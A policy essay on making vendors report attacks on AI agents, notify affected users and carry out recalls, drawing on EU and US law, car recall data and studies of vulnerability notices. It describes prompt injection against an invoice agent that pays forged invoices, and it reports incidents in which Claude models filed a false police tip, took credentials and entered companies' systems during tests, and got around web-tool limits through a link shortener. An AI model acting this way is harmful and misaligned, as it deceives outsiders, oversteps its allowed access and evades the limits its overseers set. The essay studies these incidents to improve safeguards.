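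California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to take effect in January 2027. It follows California's approach closely but gives developers 72 hours to report.

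| Law | Criminals rob a few Tallyman customers | An attack on a coding agent steals 10,000 developers' passwords and causes $200 million in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Yes | Yes, if the agent is a covered product |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, Tallyman is probably not high-risk | Probably not, for the same reason |
| AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Very unlikely | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
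| California's SB 53 | No | No, unless someone is hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, unless someone is hurt |

Only the Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers ordinary attacks on agents. The two state laws are adequately drafted for their purpose, which is to warn of disasters, but a regulator that hears only about near-disasters is unlikely to notice a weakness while the losses are still small. The state laws also would not apply to Tallyman's vendor, because it does not train large models.

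### The danger of a secret store

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it gives the authority a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities, which criminals could steal or intelligence agencies could use.

In October 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the vulnerability reporting requirement in the draft Cyber Resilience Act, which already set a 24-hour deadline. They warned that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a live list of unpatched software, and that criminals could obtain it through a leak. They also feared that governments might use the list for surveillance, and that researchers would become less willing to report weaknesses to vendors. The letter asked the EU to drop the requirement or change it. The proposed changes included a ban on using reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, a deadline of 72 hours after a fix became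 available, and an exemption for good-faith research.

China comes closest to having tested mandatory reporting to public authorities. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products there have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid anyone from passing unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, reportedly because the company had told the foreign maintainers of Log4j, which is widely used software, about a severe vulnerability without promptly telling the ministry.

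*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shared such reports with a national response centre. The centre's partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft had noted that hackers based in China were using a growing number of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and judged that the increase probably reflected the first year of the new rules. Neither publication shows that a particular report led to a particular attack. Chinese hackers were also becoming more skilled, which could explain some of the increase, so it is weaker evidence than the sharing arrangements.

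The final EU text accepted some of the experts' points. It exempts good-faith research, lets national teams delay forwarding reports, and requires strict need-to-know handling where no fix exists. But it kept the 24-hour deadline and does not expressly ban intelligence use. It may also have made the problem worse by adding an exception for a country's essential interests, which can keep details from ENISA for a time and could leave a single government holding them. The European Commission concedes that in rare cases even an unskilled attacker could build an attack from a leaked report.

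Still, the European store should be much less useful to a spy than the Chinese one. China collects vulnerabilities that attackers may not know about yet, whereas the EU requires reports only on those that some attacker is already using. A leak from the European store would spread existing attacks to more attackers, but it would not give them a set of attacks that nobody has used yet. The early warning also does not have to describe the vulnerability.

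For agents, the remaining risk would be fairly easy to reduce. The vendor's first report could name the product, what the attack let the attacker do, and the precautions users can take. The vendor could withhold the planted text until a fix was out. A vendor that can fix a hosted agent within hours could usually do so before sending any technical details. An explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence purposes would also help, although outsiders would struggle to check whether governments obeyed it.

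### What compulsory reporting achieved for cars

Since 2003, large vehicle makers in the United States have had to send NHTSA early-warning reports every quarter. Congress required this in the TREAD Act of 2000, after deadly failures of Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. Ford had replaced such tyres in other countries without telling NHTSA. The reports list claims about deaths and injuries and give the numbers of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from the field. Unlike Article 14, this duty applies even when the company does not know of a defect, so the reports can reveal a pattern that the company has missed or ignored.

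In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general published *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, an audit of how NHTSA used the data. Manufacturers had a good deal of freedom in sorting their figures into a couple of dozen broad categories, so the same fault could appear under different headings. NHTSA did not check that the reports were complete, and its statistical methods fell short of standard practice. A second audit in 2016 found that the agency had written better procedures after earlier criticism but had too few controls to ensure staff followed them.

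Some of the reports were also badly incomplete. Honda left out 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, and agreed in January 2015 to pay $70 million in penalties for this and other reporting failures. An authority that took the lack of reports as evidence of safety would have been wrong throughout that period.

Both sides can fail at once, as they did with the General Motors ignition switch. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

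By 2007, NHTSA had received a report from a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash. The trooper wrote that the ignition switch had probably moved and kept the airbags from opening. That year an agency official also proposed investigating airbags that failed to open in these cars. A panel rejected the proposal because it did not see a clear trend, and nobody connected the failures with the switch.

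In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which misled GM's investigators when they later tried to work out why only older cars failed. Like a silent fix in software, the change protected new buyers but gave existing owners no reason to act. According to federal prosecutors, GM knew by the spring of 2012 that the defect could disable the airbags and had killed people. The law required GM to tell NHTSA within five working days, but it took about 20 months. The first recall came in February 2014.

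GM paid a civil penalty of $35 million for the delay, the legal maximum at the time, and later $900 million to settle the criminal case. The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to 2.5% of turnover, which would be almost $3.9 billion for a company with GM's 2013 revenue of about $155 billion. A large fine discourages concealment, but it would not have helped NHTSA understand the trooper's report.

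A form that identifies only the finished product would be the equivalent, for agents, of NHTSA's broad categories. Werry and colleagues list fields for the product, its category and the nature of the vulnerability, among others, but none specifically for the model or the connectors inside the product. An official with five reports about five differently named agents might not realise that all of them use the same faulty connector. Filling in the extra fields would take vendors a few minutes. ENISA would also need to check the reports for common parts every week or so, since a summary every two years would come far too late to warn a sixth vendor using the same connector.

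## Telling affected users

Even if ENISA spots the shared connector and warns every vendor that uses it, somebody still has to tell the bakery that its agent has been paying forged invoices. A notice is a message with instructions, sent directly to identifiable people, unlike a security advisory or a CVE record, which people have to look for.

### The duty in Article 14(8)

Under Article 14(8) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Where necessary, it must also explain how they can limit the damage. Under the same article, the information should, where appropriate, be in a structured format that software can process automatically.

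The Act gives Tallyman's vendor 24 hours to warn the authorities but sets no fixed deadline for warning the bakery. Werry and colleagues point out that it does not require a specific format for customer notices either. These priorities seem backwards during an attack, because the bakery, unlike the Belgian response team, can switch off automatic payments in a minute.

If the vendor does not inform its users in time, the national team that received the report may do so, provided this is proportionate and necessary. But the team would have only the vendor's report, not its customer list. After a severe incident, the team may also inform the public or order the vendor to do so.

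The Act protects vendors from added liability for reporting to the authorities, but it has no such provision for notices to users. A vendor's lawyers may therefore prefer a vague notice, since a customer could use a frank one as evidence in court. Customers would lose little if the protection also covered user notices, because they could still sue over the faulty product itself.

### Why a repaired agent can still need a notice

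Fixing a vulnerability does not cancel a password that an attacker has already copied. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers read the memory of web servers, including the private keys that prove a site's identity. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) found that 73% of the vulnerable sites it tracked had installed the fix, but only 10% had replaced their certificates in the following month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. These site operators were responding to one of the most publicised flaws in the history of the internet, so a bakery that is not told about a flaw in its AI agent is unlikely to do better.

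Altered data can also outlast the repair. Suppose a forger's invoice made Tallyman save false bank details for the flour supplier. After the update, Tallyman correctly asks the owner to approve the next flour bill. The supplier's name and the amount are right, so the owner approves it, and the money goes to the forger.

Updating an agent doesn't recall emails it has sent or reverse payments it has made. The bank may be able to recover the money if the owner calls soon enough, which is a good reason to send the notice without waiting for a full technical explanation.

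Users gain less from a notice when the vendor can show that nobody was harmed. If Microsoft had complete logs to support its statement that EchoLeak had not affected any Copilot customers, the public record was probably enough. A vendor that lacks the logs to rule out an attack should notify exposed users and say plainly that it does not know whether they were attacked.

### What a useful notice contains

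The notice to the bakery could read as follows, with invented dates and version numbers:

> Between 3 August and 12 October 2026, text in an invoice could make Tallyman pay it without your approval. Your copy was at risk from 20 August, when it installed version 3.4. It installed the repaired version, 3.7, on 12 October. The repair does not reverse earlier payments. Open the payment history and look for payments since 20 August with no approval recorded. Call your bank at once about any you do not recognise. Check each supplier's saved bank details against an old invoice or by phoning the supplier on a number you already have. Tallyman may have saved false details. Tallyman could also read your email and use your bank connection. Cancel its access to both, then connect them again. Keep the activity log until you have finished. The vendor cannot see your log and does not know whether anyone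 attacked your copy.

The notice leaves out the planted line of text, as a careful advisory would. If no fix existed yet, its first instruction to the owner would be to switch off automatic payments.

The details depend on what the agent can do and who keeps its records:

| | Installed invoice agent | Coding agent in a build system | Hosted email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure dates | From the first faulty version to the user's own update | The same, but a pinned version may still be exposed | From the faulty change on the server to its repair |
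| Permissions at risk | Payments and email | Source code and software releases | Reading, sending and deleting email |
| Logs to check | Payment history on the user's machine | Build logs, public comments and past releases | Sent mail, plus the vendor's own logs |
| Credentials to replace | Bank and email connections | Code repository and cloud keys | Keys for connected accounts, and passwords in stored emails |

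An unexpected email telling people to reconnect their bank account looks a lot like phishing. If an agent handles the inbox, a criminal could also send a fake notice containing instructions for the agent. Vendors should therefore show the notice in a part of the product that the model doesn't read, and use email only to remind users to look there.

### Whether people act on notices

About three weeks after the Heartbleed flaw became public, researchers looked for servers that were still vulnerable and emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half. By the time they emailed the other half, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. A single unsolicited email had raised the patching rate by nearly half, though most of the operators who received it still hadn't patched.

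Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested which messages work best. They notified thousands of parties about industrial control systems exposed to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic. They varied whether the messages went to the network's listed contact or a national response team, and whether they explained the problem in full or briefly.

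Detailed messages sent directly to the network's contact worked best. Neither translating them into the local language nor sending reminders clearly helped. Even in the best case, most recipients did nothing, and many of the others fixed only part of the problem. Messages sent through national teams worked less well, which is a reason not to rely on the fallback in Article 14(8).

In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) tried to warn the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

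About a quarter of the sites were therefore repaired within the month, mostly without anybody reading a report, so the notices account for perhaps 15 of the 40 percentage points. Because 5.8% of the reports were delivered, they raised the overall repair rate by less than one point. If 90% had arrived, the same effect would have raised it by about 13 points. This estimate is optimistic, since owners who read email from strangers may be unusually careful, but it suggests that delivery was the main obstacle. In a second experiment, published in 2018, Stock and colleagues tested social media and telephone calls and found no clearly better alternative to email.

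Unlike these researchers, a vendor already has a relationship with its users, which gives it an advantage. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined 760,935 incidents in which attackers had taken over websites. When Google messaged the sites' owners directly, the sites were more than 50% more likely to be cleaned up, and infections were at least 62% shorter. Google could message only owners who had registered with it, and they may have been more diligent anyway, so the messages probably don't explain all of the difference. Attackers took over more than 12% of the sites again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the damage without fixing its cause.

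The largest effect came from a notice that people could not ignore. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a study run with an internet provider. It involved 220 customers whose cameras, recorders and other devices were infected with Mirai, a malicious program, and included a randomised trial. Some customers received only an email. Others had their connection restricted to a "walled garden", a small set of web pages that explained the infection and how to remove it.

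Within 14 days, 92% of the infections in the walled garden were gone. Email alone had no observable effect compared with no notice, although a trial this small could have missed a modest one. Without any notice, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared in the control group and two comparison networks, perhaps because restarting a device erases Mirai. The walled garden's advantage over no notice was therefore 18 to 34 percentage points, which is still substantial. It worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem and ran antivirus software on their computers instead.

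Tallyman's vendor could do something similar on a smaller scale by pausing only automatic payments until the owner has opened the notice and checked the payment history. The pause would annoy a bakery owner who had never received a forged invoice, so the vendor should reserve it for attacks that are already happening.

### What breach-notification laws achieved

The experiments measured individual messages. American breach-notification laws, which require organisations to tell people when certain personal data about them has leaked, show what can happen when such messages are compulsory. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years.

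States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, which let Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimate the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They compared identity theft reports made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, before and after each state adopted its law. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

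The estimate depends on victims' complaints, and people who have received a breach letter may be more likely to recognise and report a theft, which would hide some of the laws' benefit. States that passed these laws may also have taken other measures against identity theft, which would exaggerate the benefit. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examined data from 2005 to 2017. It found that states with more breaches had more thefts mostly because they were larger, but that the laws still slightly reduced identity theft.

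A breach letter plausibly reduces harm only slightly when the stolen item is a social security number, because the victim can hardly ever replace it. A user can replace an agent's access key in a few minutes, which makes the old key useless. A good notice about an agent vulnerability could therefore prevent more harm per reader than a breach letter, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### People who never bought the agent

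An agent can also affect people who have no relationship with its vendor. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

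The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That fairly describes the outcome, but the police did not explain why the tip went to spam, and a detective who had believed it could have wasted days or questioned an innocent person.

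Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have led Anthropic to tell them only about six days sooner.

Anthropic was faster with a more serious group of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company identified three incidents on Friday 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on Monday. In one case, the model took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and three days later Anthropic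 was still trying to reach the third.

Here too, detection took much longer than notification. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents as severe.

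Article 14(8) would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because they were not users of the product, no attacker had exploited it, and the model was running an internal task for Anthropic. But a customer's agent could submit the same false tip, and the police would find it just as hard to trace. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) mentions one outsider who did make contact, the operator of a link-shortening service that Claude had used to get around limits on its web tool. Outsiders can do this only if they can tell whose agent visited them, so agents should identify themselves to the websites they use.

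The US government has asked AI companies for faster reporting, but mainly to the government. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that a federal task force told AI companies in October to report and immediately correct rogue behaviour by their products. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes plans for a system that would give the government early warnings from AI companies. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and warning the government may do nothing to help an affected user such as the owner of a small website.

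A wider duty could require whoever runs an agent to notify outsiders who may need to act because the agent entered their systems, changed their data or sent them false information. A company testing its own agent would have to check the agent's logs regularly, since a deadline that starts at discovery rewards companies for not looking. The vendor of an installed agent could give customers a tool to search their own logs for such cases, but should not read every customer's logs itself.

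Sometimes only the customer knows whom to tell. Tallyman's vendor doesn't know about the flour supplier who went unpaid, so its notice should include a short explanation that the bakery can forward. If an attacker has read personal data in the bakery's email, EU data protection law may also require the bakery to inform the people whose data was read, but only when the risk to them is likely to be high.

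### Notice fatigue and contact records

The usual objection to sending more notices is that people will stop reading them. Suppose Tallyman has 10,000 customers and criminals stole money from 20 of them. If the vendor writes to everyone, only one recipient in 500 is a victim. The other 499 may remember the notice as a false alarm and ignore the next one. If only 400 customers had the faulty version and automatic payments switched on, a notice limited to them would still reach all 20 victims, who would make up one in 20 recipients.

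People do respond to some notices. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) surveyed American adults and found that 62% of those offered free credit monitoring after a breach had accepted it. The figure is self-reported, and accepting a free service is easier than checking two months of payments, but it suggests that people will act when the notice offers something specific. Many breach letters don't make it easy to act. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) examined 161 of them and found that most were long and hard to read, and that many played down the risk with words such as "may" and "might".

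Notifying only affected users creates a privacy problem, because the vendor needs to know who runs which version with which permissions. A record of this information would also identify the most vulnerable customers, and criminals would pay for it. Requiring registration would be a particular problem for users of self-hosted agents, who may have chosen them to avoid giving a company their details.

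Vendors can warn affected users without learning their settings, names or email addresses if the matching happens on the user's machine. The vendor publishes a signed file that lists the affected versions, settings and dates. Each copy of the agent downloads the whole file, compares it with its own history and displays a notice if they match. This would fit existing law, since Article 14(8) of the EU Cyber Resilience Act already encourages machine-readable information.

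However, the vendor cannot tell who has seen the notice. Copies that never connect to the vendor's server, or that were built before this feature existed, will not display it. Vendors could let users of those copies register an email address and delete it when they stop using the product, but some people will choose not to register and will miss the warning.

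## Recall, and how well car recalls work

Unlike a notice alone, which leaves the repair to whoever reads it, a recall requires the maker to provide a remedy and count how many owners receive it. Years of these counts are public for American car recalls, and they are probably the best evidence of what a similar duty could achieve for agents.

### From a suspected defect to a repaired car

A US vehicle recall depends on whether the vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that creates an "unreasonable" risk to safety. The second test leaves room for judgement. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

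NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. It can order a recall afterwards, but the manufacturer usually acts first. According to NHTSA (2026), manufacturers began 789 of the 891 vehicle recalls of 2025 without the agency's influence. The 102 recalls that the agency did influence covered slightly more than half of the vehicles recalled that year, whereas influenced recalls covered about 30% in 2024. Regulatory pressure therefore seems to matter most in the largest recalls, which cost manufacturers the most.

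NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) outlines how a recall proceeds. The manufacturer files a report identifying the vehicles, the danger and the planned remedy. Within 60 days of filing, it must send the owners a letter by first-class mail. If the repair isn't ready, this letter is an interim warning, and the manufacturer sends a second one when the repair is available. A dealer then does the work for free. The manufacturer reports the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

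Dealers may not sell or lease a new car with an unrepaired recall. The ban does not cover most used cars, and NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) notes that defects in recalled cars sold by used-car dealers have killed people. A manufacturer that hides a defect or reports it late faces civil penalties, as General Motors did over its ignition switch. In 2015, Congress raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million, and the limit now rises with inflation. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to send more notices, but it cannot make owners bring their cars in.

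The same duties apply when the manufacturer repairs a defect with an over-the-air software update. In 2025, recalls that relied at least partly on such updates covered about 4.4 million vehicles, or 15% of the total.

### How many recalled cars get the repair

The completion rate is the number of vehicles repaired divided by the number recalled, excluding any that have been scrapped, exported or stolen. If a manufacturer recalls 10,000 cars, 500 are scrapped and dealers repair 6,650, the rate is 6,650/9,500, or 70%. Cars that a dealer inspects and finds need no repair also count as repaired. Manufacturers supply all these figures, and NHTSA says it cannot verify them independently.

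For recalls that the major manufacturers began between 2018 and 2022, 62.1% of the vehicles had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of reporting. The latest figure, for recalls begun in 2024, is an average of 73.4% across all vehicle types. It probably overstates the completion rate, because it excludes recalls that had not yet reached a fifth quarterly report unless they were already complete.

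Age makes the largest difference:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Vehicles repaired, 2018–2022 recalls |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

The owner of a new car usually takes it back to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer has the owner's address. Older cars change hands and go to independent garages. In some older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles have a new owner or address each year. When workers on one pilot project knocked on owners' doors, they found that nearly half of the registration records were wrong.

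Delay also lowers the repair rate. About 67% of recalled vehicles get the repair when it is available within 60 days, but only about 45% do when it takes more than a year to become available. The largest recalls tend to be the slowest, since the manufacturer needs the most parts. From 2021 to 2025, 79% of recalls had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of recalled vehicles.

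NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors on 3,297 recalls. The three most useful were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer, and the delay before the remedy was available. Words such as "death" and "fire" in the description of the danger were not in the top three. This doesn't show that owners ignore severity, because NHTSA has no proper measure of it. The word "crash", for example, can appear in a recall for a misprinted tyre-pressure label.

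The wording of the letter seems to matter more. The evidence comes largely from the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Many owners who received letters thought the airbag might only fail to inflate. Researchers working for the recall's independent monitor found that the words "kill" and "explode" prompted more repairs than "defective" or "faulty". Bae and Benitez-Silva (2013), in *Information Transmission and Vehicle Recalls*, recommend that NHTSA again assign a hazard level to every recall, as it did before 2001, and make sure manufacturers tell owners the level. Their results suggest that more owners would then get the repair.

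Recall letters bearing the logo of a state's motor vehicle department produced two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' own notices. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) estimates that an online campaign by NHTSA added an average of 20,712 repairs to each recall not involving airbags during its first year. But even owners who understand the danger may not get the repair. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting one. An automatic software update would remove that obstacle almost entirely.

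Completion rates are much lower for products that nobody has to register. For recalls begun from 2021 to 2023, the average rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment ranged from about 5% to 40%, depending on the product and year, compared with 61.5% to 72.7% for vehicles. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to the states' registration records, which make car owners easier to find. People who can download and install an agent without giving a name are similarly hard to reach, unless the agent itself can deliver the warning and the repair.

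### Whether recalls prevent accidents

Completion rates don't show whether recalls made the roads safer. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, tried to measure the effect of recalls on accidents in the American car market. They had no records following the same drivers from year to year, so they combined successive samples of drivers' accidents with recall data and tracked groups of drivers of the same model.

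A 10% increase in a car model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. The effect was stronger for recalls classified as hazardous and for accidents that injured people, and much weaker for accidents that damaged only property. Models with higher correction rates also had fewer accidents in the years after a recall. This is roughly what one would expect if recalls work. The effect should be small because most accidents have nothing to do with a defect.

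The pair's second study, *The effects of automobile recalls on the severity of accidents* (2013), found that injuries in accidents involving recalled models became steadily less severe in the year after the recall. There was no such decline for cars that had not been recalled. Bae and Benítez-Silva suggest that dealers were gradually repairing the cars and that owners drove more carefully while they waited for repairs. The more careful driving is a benefit of the notice, and the bakery could benefit similarly by checking its payments more closely while it waited for Tallyman's vendor to finish a fix.

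The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. People who respond quickly to recall letters may be careful drivers anyway, which would explain part of the link between repairs and accidents. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue more broadly that studies based on police accident reports cannot identify causes, because the reports omit journeys that end safely and drivers may take more risks when they feel safer. This criticism seems to apply to the 2013 study, which compares injuries only among people who crashed. The two studies make it likely that recalls save lives, but they are a weak basis for predicting how many.

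### Reach times remedy

A recall can fail because too few owners get the remedy or because the remedy does too little. Let c be the completion rate and e the share of the risk that the remedy removes from each repaired unit. If every unit was equally risky to begin with, the recall reduces the total risk by

c × e.

A recall that reaches 70% of units and removes 90% of the risk from each one reduces total risk by 63%. An automatic update that reaches 99% of units but removes only 40% of the risk from each one reduces total risk by about 40%, despite its much higher completion rate.

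Units are seldom equally risky. Suppose the 30% that miss the first recall are old cars with worn parts and account for half of the original danger. The recall then removes 90% of the other half, or 45% of the total danger. The agents that miss an update could be similarly dangerous, for example if they run unattended in build systems with access to many passwords.

Attackers add a complication that worn brakes do not. A brake fails without regard to whether the car next to it has been repaired, whereas a criminal who can no longer rob updated copies of Tallyman may look for old ones. If the risk to each unrepaired copy is multiplied by k, the remaining risk, as a share of the original, is

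c(1 − e) + (1 − c)k.

With c = 0.7, e = 0.9 and k = 1, the remaining risk is 0.37, the same 63% reduction as before. If k = 2, the remaining risk is 0.67, so the recall removes only a third of the risk. If k is above about 3.1, customers as a whole are worse off than before the recall. A high completion rate is therefore even more valuable for agents than for cars.

### The Jeep that hackers stopped on a highway

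In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile internet connection while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. From miles away, they cut the power to its wheels on a highway. They had told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about the weakness months earlier. The company had released a fix shortly before *Wired* published the story, but owners had to load it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Three days after publication, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

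A demonstration showed that strangers could stop a car on a highway, which was enough evidence of a safety risk for American recall law to apply. A reporting duty like the Cyber Resilience Act's would not have covered the attack, because no criminal was known to have used it.

Fiat Chrysler mailed owners USB sticks with the new software, which they had to plug in themselves. Meanwhile, the mobile network blocked the traffic that the attack depended on. The block protected every connected car at once, including those whose owners never installed the update, but a completion rate would not include that protection. If an installed agent calls a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor can sometimes do the same, for example by refusing dangerous requests from old versions until their users update.

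NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The researchers kept testing, and in 2016 they showed that they could turn a Jeep's steering wheel at speed using a laptop plugged into the car. The recall had closed the remote route, but the car's internal network still accepted false commands from anyone who found another way in. Similarly, a harness repair that keeps one source of planted text away from a model leaves the model vulnerable to planted text from other sources.

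### Tesla's Autopilot update

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA investigated the system for more than two years and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it in foreseeable ways. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

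Tesla sent the remedy over the air. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7% of the cars had it by the first quarterly report, for early 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. The remaining 1.2% is 23,728 cars. Few recalls that require a dealer visit come close to that completion rate.

The remedy had five parts. Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and applied stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. It also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Finally, it added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting on, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow down more noticeably.

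In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether all this was enough. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the agency's concerns:

- It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.
- With the camera that watches the driver covered, the agency's test centre could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
- The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it even while driving.
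- Tesla had released separate updates for related crash risks, such as skidding on wet roads, without including them in the recall.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the remedy failed, since it might have prevented many others. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on, with and without the update, so that it could compare crashes per mile. The test-centre result is more worrying because the centre compared the warnings directly and found that one had not improved in at least one important condition.

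Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest possible remedy. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, so how much of the risk the update removed is still unknown more than two years after the inquiry opened. If it removed 30% of the risk in each car, the recall reduced the overall risk by about 30%, less than an ordinary recall that almost completely repairs 62% of cars.

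Another Tesla recall was easier to judge. In early 2025, the company recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose their power steering because of an electrical problem, and sent a software update to address it. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. An engineer can measure whether the steering assistance still cuts out, just as a programmer can check whether Claude Code still opens the neighbouring folder. It is harder to judge whether drivers misuse Autopilot less or whether a model resists planted instructions, because both are matters of behaviour.

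### Waymo's recalls of its own fleet

Waymo owns and operates its driverless taxis, so it can update them without writing to anyone or waiting for owners to agree. This makes its recalls the closest match to recalls of a hosted agent. The remedy should reach almost every car, so any danger that remains should come mostly from an inadequate remedy.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some of them drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that this had happened several times in San Francisco and Phoenix, and that every recalled car had the fault. In November, Waymo issued another recall for a very similar problem. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Being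 able to update every car did not prevent the second recall. The June remedy may have been incomplete, or the cars may have made the same mistake in new ways.

No final fix was ready in November, so the cars stayed off freeways. This eliminated the freeway danger but made journeys slower. Tallyman's vendor could likewise switch off automatic payments, so a recall rule for agents should allow vendors to disable a dangerous function as a temporary remedy.

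Waymo had little choice about filing the recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's motor vehicle department had barred the cars from the state's freeways days before the filings, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem. Its second November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic.

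Outsiders have often noticed when Waymo's software was still failing. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, reported that the company's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. Waymo then issued a recall. Police officers and passengers can see a car break the rules, and school bus cameras can record it, but there may be no witness if a hosted email agent leaks a password after an inadequate repair.

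### What carries over to agents

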